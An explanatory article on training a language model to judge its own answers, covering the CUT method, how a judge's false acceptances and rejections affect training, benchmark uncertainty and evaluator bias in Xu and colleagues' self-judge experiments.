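# Training a language model to judge its own answers: how much judgment data it needs and how the judge's errors limit alignment

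## What is a self-judge, and why would anyone train one?

A self-judge is a language model that evaluates the responses of another copy of itself. Developers copy the model they want to improve, called the target model, and train the copy on a few thousand written critiques of the target's responses. The copy then critiques new responses, and the developers train the target on those critiques. This is one of a family of methods that use AI systems for feedback that used to come from paid human annotators.

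Language models need feedback because their first stage of training, pretraining, only teaches them to continue text. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then rambles about the governor of Florida, a convention on plant varieties and the Gregorian calendar. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, adjusting its internal weights to make the wanted kind of text more probable. Alignment is the part of this work that aims at behavior people want, such as following instructions, telling the truth and declining to help with harm.

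The simplest way to align a model is to train it to imitate good responses. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reasons to Reject?* that such demonstrations don't show the model what to avoid and don't address the mistakes that this particular model makes. Feedback on the model's own responses can do both.

### A score, a preference or a judgment

One of the problems that Xu and colleagues use as an illustration runs as follows: James buys five packs of beef, each pack weighs four pounds, and beef costs $5.50 a pound. How much did he pay? Suppose the target model responds "$27.50", having multiplied packs by price and ignored the weight. (He paid $110.) Feedback on that response could take any of these forms:

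- A score: 2 out of 10.
- A preference between two responses: "$110" is better than "$27.50".
- A written judgment: "The response multiplies the number of packs by the price per pound. Each pack weighs 4 pounds, so James bought 20 pounds." A verdict follows: "No", the response is not good.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first ChatGPT, usually starts with preferences. People compare pairs of responses, developers train a separate "reward model" on those comparisons to score responses, and the target model learns to produce responses that score well. Unlike a score or a preference, a judgment shows where the $27.50 went wrong, which is why Xu and colleagues expected to get more out of each example. A dataset can also combine these forms. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses UltraFeedback in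 its experiments, a public dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4 rates responses to 64,000 prompts and gives a written reason for each rating.

### Why feedback moved from people to models

RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, and developers may have to collect them again if they change what they want from the model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) removed human labels from the part of the process that teaches a model to avoid harm. The team at Anthropic wrote roughly ten principles and had a model apply them.

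In the first stage of the method, a model responds to a prompt that invites a harmful answer, critiques its response against one of the principles, and rewrites it. In one example, the model recommends an app for getting into a neighbor's wifi, then notes in its critique that this invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten responses. In the second stage, a model picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and these picks replace human preferences about harm in RLHF. The labels for helpfulness still come from humans. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels of harm.

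Cost also favored AI feedback over human labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that an AI preference label cost about 6 cents and a human one 67 cents (304 words of reading at 11 cents per 50 words), excluding the cost of training annotators or setting up the model. For 2026, Lambert gives $1 to more than $10 for a piece of human preference data and less than one cent for AI feedback, which raises the ratio from about 11 to at least 100.

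Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise and a lot of bias. Collecting more AI labels averages out the noise but not the bias, because a judge that overrates confident prose will keep overrating it however many labels it produces. A statistical overview with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), states the substitution of AI for human labels formally, replacing the probability that a human prefers response *y*₁ to *y*₂ for a prompt *x* with the probability that an AI does. Whether this substitution works depends on how far apart the two probabilities are and how the difference affects a model trained on the AI's labels.

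AI feedback is now routine, though Lambert notes that it has not fully replaced human data, which companies still see as a major technical advantage. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, it wrote that Claude produces many kinds of training data for future versions, including rankings of possible responses.

### Why make the judge out of the target model

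Most AI feedback has come from a model at least as strong as the one being trained, which for a developer with a small model means calling someone else's large one. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes organizations that run small models on their own machines because of privacy rules, cost or response time. If such an organization samples *K* responses to each of *N* prompts, an outside judge has to evaluate about *N* × *K* responses. Eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts would require 80,000 evaluations, and each would send text outside the organization. A self-judge needs outside help only while it is learning to judge.

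A developer at the frontier may have no stronger model to use as a judge. Xu and colleagues observe that using GPT-4 as the judge assumes a very strong model already exists. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue that human preferences may cap what a model can learn, and that a reward model frozen during training cannot improve along with the model it scores. They therefore had the model score its own responses. Large developers have since adopted versions of this idea. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of technical notes on DeepSeek-V4, the model in training also acts as the judge on tasks whose results are hard to verify, with very little human annotation.

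Lambert thinks that training your own judge is generally unnecessary unless the task involves substantial private information, because the leading models have already been trained extensively to judge. That seems right for anyone who can afford those models and is allowed to send them the data. It leaves self-judges to the organizations that Kou and colleagues have in mind, and to frontier developers that have no stronger model to use. Even Kou and colleagues describe purely self-driven training signals as often unstable and prone to drift. In their method, the small model ranks its responses using one answer from a stronger model as a reference.

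### The loop, step by step

Xu and colleagues worked with LLaMA2-chat-13b, an open model of 13 billion parameters that was already well behind GPT-4 at the time. GPT-4 served as the reference judge, meaning the judge whose verdicts a study treats as correct. With their choices filled in, the loop looks like this:

1. Collect judgments from the reference judge. The target model responds to a set of instructions, here from a public collection named Stanford Alpaca. GPT-4 reads each instruction and response. It replies only "perfect" if it finds nothing wrong, and otherwise lists the mistakes.
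2. Fine-tune a copy of the target model on those judgments. The copy receives an instruction and a response, and learns to write the judgment and then "Yes" or "No" for whether the response is perfect. This copy is the self-judge.
3. Let the self-judge label new responses. The target model responds to 1,000 fresh instructions and the self-judge writes a judgment of each. GPT-4 has no part in this step.
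4. Train the target model on the new sets of instruction, response and judgment.

Steps 3 and 4 make up one round, and a developer can repeat them as long as the target keeps improving. Xu and colleagues ran the loop with two self-judges, one trained on 3,000 judgments and the other on 5,000.

A self-judge still depends on outside judgments, because the examples in step 1 teach it what counts as a mistake. If GPT-4 systematically overlooks some kind of error, a model trained on its judgments has no examples from which to learn to catch it. Lee and colleagues also use outside judgments to train a single model both to respond and to pick the better of two responses. The correct picks come from human annotators in one of their datasets and from GPT-4 in the other. Similarly, the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) classes rewards from evaluators that use domain-specific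 scoring criteria as still human-grounded, because medical records, conversations and human standards determine what the evaluator learns to reward.

Some systems prompt the model to judge without training it to do so. One example is *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for models that reason about sound. A copy of the model compares each line of reasoning with the others sampled for the same question, and the average result becomes a reward. The method also uses an outside signal, a separate reward for the outcome, to keep accuracy in the objective. The self-critique mainly distinguishes between lines of reasoning that receive the same outcome reward.

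Designs also differ in whether the judge changes during training. In the loop above, the judge stays fixed while the target is updated. *What Is Missing* (2026) compares a frozen judge with a "moving" one, where the model currently in training writes the critiques. A moving judge might improve with the target, but it can also get worse with it, and the target would then be trained against a changing standard. The paper therefore presents the hypothesis that a frozen judge gives steadier training, even if it is the weaker of the two.

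### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A yes-or-no verdict can fail in two directions:

| | Judge accepts the response | Judge faults the response |
|---|---|---|
| Response is good | correct | false rejection |
| Response is flawed | false acceptance | correct |

Passing "$27.50" as perfect would be a false acceptance, and finding fault with "$110" would be a false rejection (papers often call these "false positives" and "false negatives"). In practice, the labels "good" and "flawed" come from the reference judge, so when an experiment relies on GPT-4, the table counts disagreements with GPT-4, some of which may be GPT-4's own mistakes.

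A judge's two errors, rejecting good responses and accepting flawed ones, should be measured separately because good and flawed responses are rarely equally common. GPT-4 found nothing wrong with 713 of 1,000 responses from LLaMA2-chat-13b. A judge that accepted every response would therefore agree with GPT-4 71% of the time, even though it accepted all 287 that GPT-4 faulted. Accuracy alone can thus make a useless judge look good. The Youden index, which is the share of good responses accepted minus the share of flawed responses accepted, would be zero for this judge.

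### AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA

Xu and colleagues measured whether the target model had improved with several benchmarks, of which two matter most for the self-judge.

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's responses to those of a fixed baseline model, over 805 typical user instructions. It is therefore a form of AI feedback, with its own biases. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised one model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% just by prompting it for detailed responses instead of concise ones. Win rates also depend on the baseline. Xu and colleagues compare against DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model, so their figures look far higher than later ones against GPT-4 Turbo.

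*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measures whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions. Its 38 categories contain 817 questions that some people would get wrong. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, for example, the largest model tested on that question answered that you get seven years of bad luck. In one version of the benchmark, the model writes full answers. Xu and colleagues use the multiple-choice version, in which the model writes nothing and its score depends on how much probability it gives to true reference answers compared with false ones. A higher score means the model gives relatively less probability to familiar myths. This is only indirect evidence about hallucination, which is when a model writing freely presents false or invented statements as fact.

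## How does a model learn from a written judgment, and what does a wrong judgment do to it?

Step 4 of the loop trains the target model on sets of instruction, response and judgment. Xu and colleagues designed Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT) for this step. CUT uses the judgment to find the words at fault in a flawed response, then trains the model to avoid those words and keep the rest. Simpler methods have drawbacks. A model trained to imitate the responses learns the flawed ones too, and a model trained to write the judgments may become a better critic without responding any better.

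### From a critique to a penalty on particular words

CUT needs three kinds of training example, which Xu and colleagues illustrate with the beef problem:

- A good response with praise. The response reaches $110, and the judgment calls it satisfactory.
- A flawed response with its true critique. The response reaches $27.50, and the judgment points out that it never multiplies by the total weight of the beef.
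- The same flawed response with fake praise. The developers replace the critique with the sentence that calls a response satisfactory.

The judge supplies the first two. The third costs nothing, because the praise is a stock sentence.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. CUT puts the judgment into the prompt beside the instruction, as if asking for a response that would deserve that judgment. It then runs the flawed response through the model twice, once with the true critique in the prompt and once with the fake praise, and compares the probability of each token. The token "27" is likely when the prompt contains a critique about a forgotten multiplication and much less likely when it contains praise, while "James" is about as likely in both cases. The difference shows which words the critique is about,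 so nobody has to mark them by hand.

CUT flags a token as inappropriate when

*p*(token | critique) − λ · *p*(token | fake praise) > 0

Both probabilities also depend on the instruction and on the response up to that token. λ is at least 1 and sets how large the difference must be. Suppose λ = 1.1 and "27" has a probability of 0.6 with the critique and 0.2 with the praise. Then 0.6 − 1.1 × 0.2 = 0.38, so CUT flags it. If "James" has a probability of 0.5 both times, the result is 0.5 − 1.1 × 0.5 = −0.05, and CUT keeps it.

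A higher λ flags fewer tokens. For example, a token with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.43 is flagged at λ = 1.1 but not at 1.2. The code released by Xu and colleagues uses 1.1 for the first round of training on the model's own responses and 1.2 for training on a ready-made set of judgments.

Training then adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the wanted behavior. In a flawed response, each token contributes one of two amounts:

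- −log *p* if CUT kept it, which falls as the token becomes more probable
- −α log(1 − *p*) if CUT flagged it, which falls as the token becomes less probable

Here *p* is the token's probability given only the instruction, without a judgment, because users won't supply one. Xu and colleagues tried penalty weights (α) from 0.25 to 1.

CUT adds a second loss term that contrasts good responses with flawed ones. This term raises the probability of a good response when the prompt contains only the instruction, and of a flawed response when the prompt also contains its critique. The model learns to write "$27.50" when the prompt includes a critique that fits that answer. This should also help with flagging, which only works if the model can match a critique to the kind of response it describes.

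### The same calculation with a wrong judgment

If the judge wrongly accepts "$27.50" as satisfactory, it gives no critique. CUT then has nothing to contrast, so it flags no tokens and treats the response as good. Every token, including "27", gets the −log *p* loss, and the model learns to imitate the mistake.

A false rejection, in which the judge faults a correct response, does the most direct harm when the critique is specific enough for the model to connect it to particular words. Suppose the judge writes "The total should be $100, not $110" when $110 is correct. Because this critique mentions $110, the model might give "110" a probability of 0.9 with the critique in the prompt and 0.7 with the praise. At λ = 1.1, the result is 0.9 − 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.13, and CUT penalizes the right answer. If the judge had written only "The arithmetic is wrong", the probability of "110" would probably be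 lower with the critique than with the praise, say 0.3 against 0.7. The result would then be −0.47, and CUT would reinforce "110".

A judgment can also give the right verdict and still teach the model the wrong thing. In Xu and colleagues' illustration, the flawed response begins "James had 4 packs of beef that were 5 pounds each", which swaps the two numbers in the problem, and the critique doesn't mention the swap. CUT then trains the model to repeat the misreading, unless the contrast flags those words anyway. A critique that blames the wrong sentence is worse, because the model learns to avoid correct words and repeat the faulty ones. Neither error counts as a false acceptance or a false rejection, because the judge was right that the response was flawed.

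The loss also determines how strongly a wrong judgment affects the model, which computes each token's probability *p* from a raw score. With α = 1, and ignoring the averaging over the response, −log *p* raises a token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, and −log(1 − *p*) lowers it in proportion to *p*. For a token with a probability of 0.9, these factors are 0.1 and 0.9. False praise of a confident mistake therefore changes little, while an invented fault in a confident correct answer has nine times the effect and makes the correct tokens less likely. At a probability of 0.1 the factors are reversed, so false praise of a rare mistake has the larger effect. Because a model's own responses consist mostly of tokens it considers likely, a self-judge that invents specific faults may do more active damage than one that is too lenient.

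Xu and colleagues expected an inaccurate judge to cause both kinds of mislabeling, and warned that these errors may increase hallucination. They didn't measure how many tokens their self-judge mislabeled.

### How much depends on finding the right words

Most of the evidence on CUT comes from Shepherd, a public set of 1,317 judgments on tasks such as math word problems and commonsense reasoning. Xu and colleagues (2024) report that training on it with CUT raised the AlpacaEval score of LLaMA2-13b, a pretrained model with no alignment training, from 1.87 to 61.06 (the 2023 version of the paper gives 62.56). When they trained the same model to imitate the responses and ignored the judgments, it scored 7.56.

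The same comparison on LLaMA2-chat-13b, which had already been through alignment training, comes close to testing a judge that praises everything. The general instruction-following data contained no examples of good responses with praise, so training the model to imitate every response amounts to accepting every flawed one. In the 2023 version, this lowered the chat model's score from 81.09 to 27.24 on AlpacaEval and from 45.44 to 37.28 on TruthfulQA. Training on the same data with CUT raised its AlpacaEval score to 87.24. The drop overstates the effect of false praise in a self-judging loop, because the responses in Shepherd were not the model's own and imitating them also changed its style. The comparison does show that the data was useful because of its judgments rather than its responses.

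Xu and colleagues removed parts of CUT to see which mattered. Without the first loss term, which contains the contrast between true critique and fake praise, the chat model's TruthfulQA score fell from 52.58 (48.84 in the 2023 version) to 39.01. When they kept the penalty but applied it to every token of a flawed response, training did not converge, plausibly because most words in a flawed response are fine and the penalty also fell on ordinary grammar and correct facts. The model also needs examples of what to do. Leaving out the good responses did the most damage on a separate summarization task, where a score for overlap with reference summaries fell from 40.05 to 27.73.

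Too much praise was also a problem. Even accurate praise may give CUT nothing to flag. GPT-4 had praised most of the chat model's responses, and Xu and colleagues got better results by keeping only a quarter of those. They also tried UltraFeedback's own judgments, which tend to praise a response's strengths. The model scored 83.19 on AlpacaEval with these, and 86.36 with new judgments written to find faults in the same responses.

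More recent experiments test directly whether this kind of contrast finds real errors. In self-distillation, the model responds, rescores its response with feedback in the prompt, and learns from the difference. The prompt now asks for a correct solution, so the feedback should make a faulty token less likely, rather than more likely as in CUT. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, used error messages and failed tests as feedback on programming problems. Their 8-billion-parameter model solved 48.8% of the test problems, compared with 41.2% when trained on a single reward per response. When they averaged the token-level signal into one number per response, much of the gain disappeared, but the result still beat the plain reward. So the content of the feedback helps, and applying it to particular tokens helps further. The advantage shrank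 with smaller models, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse than with plain rewards.

A judge's critiques are less reliable than error messages. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) compared a strong and a weak critic on logic puzzles and competition mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 quoted a passage within five sentences of a known error in 57% to 67% of wrong attempts. Qwen3-1.7B, the small model that had written the attempts, did so in 18% to 21%, partly because it often paraphrased instead of quoting. Both critics could see the reference solution, which a model judging its own answers normally lacks.

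The weaker critiques also produced a weaker training signal. With GPT-5.2's critiques in the prompt, the probability of the faulty text fell by 0.54 to 0.90 standard deviations relative to error-free parts of the same attempt. With the small model's own critiques, it fell by 0.07 to 0.14. But in a small training run with a different, larger model, self-written critiques produced most of the gain that GPT-5.2's critiques did, so a weak signal can still be useful.

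Maniparambil and colleagues then separated each critique into its quotation of the error and its explanation. The quotation mostly determined where the model's probabilities changed, and the explanation mostly determined whether they moved away from the error. On one task, a larger model given only the quotation made the faulty text more probable. A judge therefore has to both locate the error and explain it correctly, and a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show whether it has done either.

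A correct reference solution cannot replace a critique of the model's actual response. Maniparambil and colleagues found that a reference solution produced almost no signal at the errors. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that it lowered the probability of correct steps too, because the reference solution words them differently. When they trained a small model on 282 math problems, average accuracy was 35.83% with a step-by-step critique, 30.56% with the reference solution, and 19.72% with a right-or-wrong reward. The test had only 30 problems, and each figure is the best from several points in training, so the size of the gaps is uncertain.

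Kara and Ersoy also noticed that when the critic accurately wrote "This step is correct" but didn't repeat the step, the model's probabilities drifted away from that step. So some mislabeling comes from the contrast rather than the judge. *AVSD* (2026) measured this for a standard form of self-distillation and found that 12.3% of the most influential tokens received credit in the wrong direction.

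### Where a wrong label goes in other methods

Before CUT, the usual way to train on judgments was to have a model revise its response using the critique and then imitate the revision. The first stage of Constitutional AI also works this way. With this method, a wrong judgment does harm only if the model follows it when revising. If the judge invents a fault in "$110" and the model changes its answer to a wrong one, training raises the probability of every token in the wrong answer.

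The approach also depends on how well the model can revise. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Shepherd, it raised LLaMA2-13b to only 4.01 on AlpacaEval and made the chat model slightly worse, at 79.31. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) develops a newer version, which trains the model to give on its first try the response it would otherwise give only after feedback. Developers can also check the revisions before training on them. In one comparison, Hübotter and colleagues trained only on revised programs that passed the tests and reached 42.7%, below the 48.8% from token-level feedback.

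Direct preference optimization (DPO), the most common simple form of preference training, makes the preferred response in a pair more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. A wrong label swaps the two, so training favors the response with "$27.50" over the one with "$110". The label applies to whole responses, so it doesn't limit the damage to the words that differ.

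With scalar rewards, one wrong label can affect several responses. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same prompt and, in its simplest form, compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose four responses to the beef problem include one correct answer:

| Response | Correct rewards | Signal | Rewards with one false acceptance | Signal |
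|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +0.50 |
| $27.50 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | +0.50 |
| $22 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |
| $20 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |

The mistake rewards "$27.50", weakens the reward for the right answer and doubles the penalty on the other two. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) points out that every token in a response gets the same signal, however much it contributed. When all four responses are wrong, correct rewards give no signal, which *AVSD* found in 29.6% of its examples. If the judge accepts one of those responses, it trains the model toward a wrong answer, with no right answer to compete with it.

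A written judgment can therefore help a model more per example than a reward can, but it can also be wrong in more ways. Both can be wrong about the response overall, though a judgment that gets this right can still be wrong about where the fault is, why it is a fault or how to fix it.

The distinction between the two is also less sharp than it was in 2023. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), a model receives only a right-or-wrong verdict on its response and then revises the response itself. The corrections concentrate on a small number of tokens, which the model locates without being told where to look. A false rejection would presumably lead such a model to search for an error that isn't there.

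### Are judgments better than preferences?

Xu and colleagues compared CUT with DPO directly, using 1,000 instructions from UltraFeedback with four responses each. For DPO, they turned GPT-4's scores into 4,972 preference pairs. For CUT, they used GPT-4's judgments of the same 4,000 responses, first the original ones and then the new ones that looked for faults. The 2023 version gives these results:

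| Training of LLaMA2-chat-13b | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.09 | 45.44 |
| DPO | 62.89 | 52.70 |
| CUT, original judgments | 83.19 | 50.48 |
| CUT, fault-finding judgments | 86.36 | 53.18 |

Most of CUT's 23.47-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval comes from DPO doing badly. The model scored 18 points lower with DPO than with no training, which suggests a problem with that run or its data more than a general weakness of learning from preferences. On TruthfulQA the two methods were within half a point, and DPO was slightly ahead on the three other multiple-choice benchmarks. Xu and colleagues themselves say a fair comparison is hard because the data differ in format and perhaps in quality.

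CUT also had an advantage in its data. After the original judgments gave poor results, GPT-4 wrote new ones to suit the method, which the notes to the released code describe as "only negative judgments". The preference pairs were not rewritten. With the original judgments, CUT leads DPO by 20.30 points on AlpacaEval but trails it on TruthfulQA.

AlpacaEval's preference for detailed responses may also explain part of the gap. When asked for help with handwriting, the DPO model asked what the user wanted to work on, while the CUT model gave a numbered list of tips. When asked how US states got their names, the CUT model went through them one by one, which Xu and colleagues present as an example of greater specificity. But it traced "Wyoming" to a Dakota word, when the name comes from the Delaware language and originally belonged to a valley in Pennsylvania. A grader that prefers specific responses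 without checking them would reward that kind of hallucination.

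## Did a model trained on 5,000 judgments manage to align itself?

The model partly managed to align itself. LLaMA2-chat-13b gained 4.17 points on AlpacaEval and 3.02 on TruthfulQA after one round of training on judgments from a self-judge that had learned from 5,000 GPT-4 judgments. Training on GPT-4's own judgments in the same way produced roughly twice those gains. Another self-judge, trained on 3,000 judgments, gave little improvement.

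Xu and colleagues conclude that a developer can align a model using a judge made from that same model, and that a capable judge needs "a moderate number of high-quality training instances". Their evidence, which comes largely from GPT-4's preferences, reasonably supports the first conclusion for a single round. The experiment only suggests the second, because it compared just two data sizes.

### Five rounds with GPT-4 as the judge

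The training data for both self-judges came from an experiment in which GPT-4 did all the judging. Each round used 1,000 new instructions, and the target model as updated with CUT in one round wrote the responses for the next. The 2024 version of the paper gives these scores:

| GPT-4 judgments used so far | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.44 | 81.09 |
| 1,000 | 50.56 | 89.75 |
| 2,000 | 51.67 | 90.23 |
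| 3,000 | 52.69 | 91.04 |
| 4,000 | 52.56 | 91.68 |
| 5,000 | 52.96 | 90.68 |

Scores on three other benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning moved by less than a point.

The first round accounts for 8.66 of the 10.59 points gained on AlpacaEval by round four, and the model learned from only about 465 examples in that round. GPT-4 had faulted 287 of the first 1,000 responses, and the settings that Xu and colleagues released for this round keep those 287 and a quarter of the other 713.

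In round five the AlpacaEval score fell by a point. Xu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. GPT-4's judgments contain some mistakes, and may no longer be accurate enough to improve the target model now that it is this strong. Or the target model may lack knowledge, in areas such as mathematics and science, that judgments can't supply.

Both explanations are plausible, but the one-point drop may just be chance. With 805 instructions, the difference between two scores near 91 has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The rise of 1.93 points between rounds one and four isn't clearly distinguishable from chance either. The TruthfulQA score rose slightly in round five.

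The top scores on the benchmark were also close to the maximum. The documentation for *AlpacaEval* lists GPT-4 itself at 95.3 on this version, Claude at 88.4 and ChatGPT at 86.1. After a single round, a 13-billion-parameter model had overtaken the versions of Claude and ChatGPT on that list. It's hard to believe that 465 examples made it the better assistant overall. According to Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, the benchmark's official page, the instructions are mostly simple. A small model can give answers to simple instructions that GPT-4 rates highly without matching larger models on hard ones.

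Xu and colleagues write that the first round beat training on Shepherd's ready-made judgments on both benchmarks, and they take this as evidence that judgments of a model's own responses are more effective. But in the 2024 results, training on Shepherd scored 52.58 on TruthfulQA and 90.73 on AlpacaEval, both higher than the first round with GPT-4. The claim would fit the lower Shepherd scores in the 2023 version, so it may be left over from before they revised the method. This matters because the case for training a model to judge itself is stronger if the model needs feedback on its own mistakes in particular.

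### Replacing GPT-4 with a copy of the target

Xu and colleagues then trained the two self-judges on these GPT-4 judgments. They had each self-judge label the original LLaMA2-chat-13b's responses to 1,000 new instructions, and trained a separate version of the target on each set of labels.

Xu and colleagues describe the 3,000-judgment self-judge as having "limited effectiveness" and show its results as bars in a chart. For the one trained on 5,000, adding the reported gains to the starting scores allows a comparison with GPT-4:

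| What the target learned from | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.44 | 81.09 |
| 1,000 judgments by the self-judge | 48.46 | 85.26 |
| 1,000 judgments by GPT-4 | 50.56 | 89.75 |
| 5,000 judgments by GPT-4, over five rounds | 52.96 | 90.68 |

The self-judge achieved about 59% of GPT-4's one-round gain on TruthfulQA (3.02 of 5.12 points) and 48% on AlpacaEval (4.17 of 8.66), a respectable result for a 13-billion-parameter model used in place of a much larger one.

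The last row is less favorable to the self-judge. Training the target directly on Xu and colleagues' 5,000 GPT-4 judgments raised its AlpacaEval score by 9.59 points. Using the same judgments to train a judge, and then training the target on that judge's labels, raised it by 4.17. Even training directly on only the first 1,000 GPT-4 judgments raised the score more than using all 5,000 through the self-judge.

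A self-judge could still be worth having because it can label as many responses as the developer has computing power for. But in the experiment, each self-judge labeled only 1,000 responses, for a target model that hadn't been trained on the GPT-4 judgments. A developer would probably train the target on those 5,000 judgments first, then test whether the self-judge could improve it further. Xu and colleagues didn't try that, or a second round with the self-judge. More labels might have closed some of the gap with GPT-4, but they wouldn't correct the self-judge's consistent mistakes.

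### Could the gains be chance?

Xu and colleagues report one score per setting and no error bars, but the size of each benchmark gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. A different set of 805 instructions would have produced a slightly different win rate. If a model wins a share *p* of *n* comparisons, the standard error of that share is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error of the self-judge's result is √(0.8526 × 0.1474 / 805), or 1.25 percentage points, close to the 1.2 that the AlpacaEval documentation lists for ChatGPT at a similar win rate. For the untrained model it is 1.38. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(1.25² + 1.38²) = 1.86. The gain of 4.17 points is then 2.2 standard errors, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 7.8. So the self-judge probably helped, but the size of the improvement is unclear.

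The evidence that it did worse than GPT-4 is slightly stronger, with a gap of 4.49 points on AlpacaEval, or 2.7 standard errors. The 48% figure is much less certain than it looks because it is the ratio of two uncertain differences. Under the same assumptions, the data are consistent with anything from roughly 10% to 80% of GPT-4's gain.

*No One Size Fits All* (2026) explains that a model's score on each TruthfulQA question is a share of probability, which can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Such scores vary less than right-or-wrong marks with the same average, so the formula above gives only an upper limit on the standard error. With 817 questions, that limit is about 1.75 points for each model and 2.5 for the difference between them. At that limit, a gain of 3.02 points would be only 1.2 standard errors.

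These figures are probably too pessimistic because both models answered the same questions. A question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels out when the scores are compared question by question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends that developers report these paired differences. Even with the upper limit for each model's error, the TruthfulQA gain would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the correlation between the two models' scores was above about 0.6. A correlation that high seems likely for two versions of the same model after light training, but Xu and colleagues don't report it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also averages over repeated answers, which can reveal differences several times smaller.

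Other sources of error work in the opposite direction. Neither calculation includes variation between training runs, such as the order of the examples or which 1,000 instructions the target happened to receive. Training each self-judge several times would have measured this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error of 1.86 above were 40% too small, the true value would be 3.1, and the AlpacaEval gain could no longer be distinguished from chance.

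### GPT-4 as both teacher and examiner

GPT-4 both wrote the judgments that trained the self-judge and picked the winners on AlpacaEval. The target model could therefore have moved toward GPT-4's preferences without becoming more useful to people. According to the benchmark's documentation, an automatic evaluator may favor models fine-tuned on outputs from the model it uses.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of bias in *Preference Leakage*. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each produced training data for a separate copy of a smaller "student" model, Mistral-7B. Both models then judged the two students' responses against each other. If neither judge were biased, each student should do about equally well with either one. But when the students had learned to imitate their teachers' responses, each teacher rated its own student 23.6% above the average of the two judges' ratings.

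In another version of the experiment, the teachers only gave feedback on pairs of responses, and the students learned from those preferences with DPO. The bias fell to 5.2%, or 2.7% on a later version of AlpacaEval alone. This setup is closer to the self-judge experiment, where the target trains on its own responses and doesn't copy GPT-4's prose. A bias of 5.2% means that a student winning half its comparisons on average would win 52.6% with its own teacher as judge and 47.4% with the other teacher. Those percentages don't transfer directly to a different benchmark and training method, but a bias of that size would matter compared with a gain of 4.17 points.

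GPT-4 influenced the target indirectly, through the self-judge, but that may not offer much protection against bias. When Li and colleagues had a student write the training data for a second student, most of the bias remained (19.3% with the same instructions and 22.3% with different ones, against 23.6% for direct training). Those students were imitating responses, however, and style and formatting carried much of the bias, so a chain of critiques might pass on less of it.

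The same bias could also make the self-judge look worse than it was. The target trained on GPT-4's own judgments was exposed more directly to GPT-4's preferences, so GPT-4 may have overrated that target more. If so, the self-judge recovered more than 48% of the real improvement. Rescoring all the models with human raters or a judge from another developer would help settle this.

GPT-4 is a reasonably good judge in general. On instructions that four people had also judged, the AlpacaEval evaluator agreed with the majority 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single person against the other three. But when two responses differed noticeably in length, it chose the longer one 68% of the time, compared with 64% for people. Training on critiques about missing details could easily lengthen responses, so some of the gain may come from length. AlpacaEval added controls for length only after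 Xu and colleagues first ran these experiments.

TruthfulQA avoids the problem because it is scored against a fixed answer key, not by a judge. The 3.02-point gain there is the best sign that training with the self-judge did more than match GPT-4's preferences. But *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) reports a finding by Turner and Kurzeja that a decision tree, a simple set of yes-or-no rules, can score almost 80% on TruthfulQA without using the questions. The true answers must therefore differ from the false ones in ways that have little to do with the question. Training that made a model favor a certain kind of wording, perhaps a more cautious one, could raise its score without adding any knowledge.

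### Did the extra 2,000 judgments make the difference?

Xu and colleagues attribute the second self-judge's better result to its larger training set. This is plausible, but two self-judges are too few to separate the effect of data from chance. Even if the 3,000-judgment self-judge had gained nothing on AlpacaEval, the difference between the two would be only 4.17 points, with a standard error of about 1.9. Any gain it did make would narrow the difference and make it less certain. Two training-set sizes also cannot show how many judgments a judge needs to become useful, or whether 10,000 would be better than 5,000.

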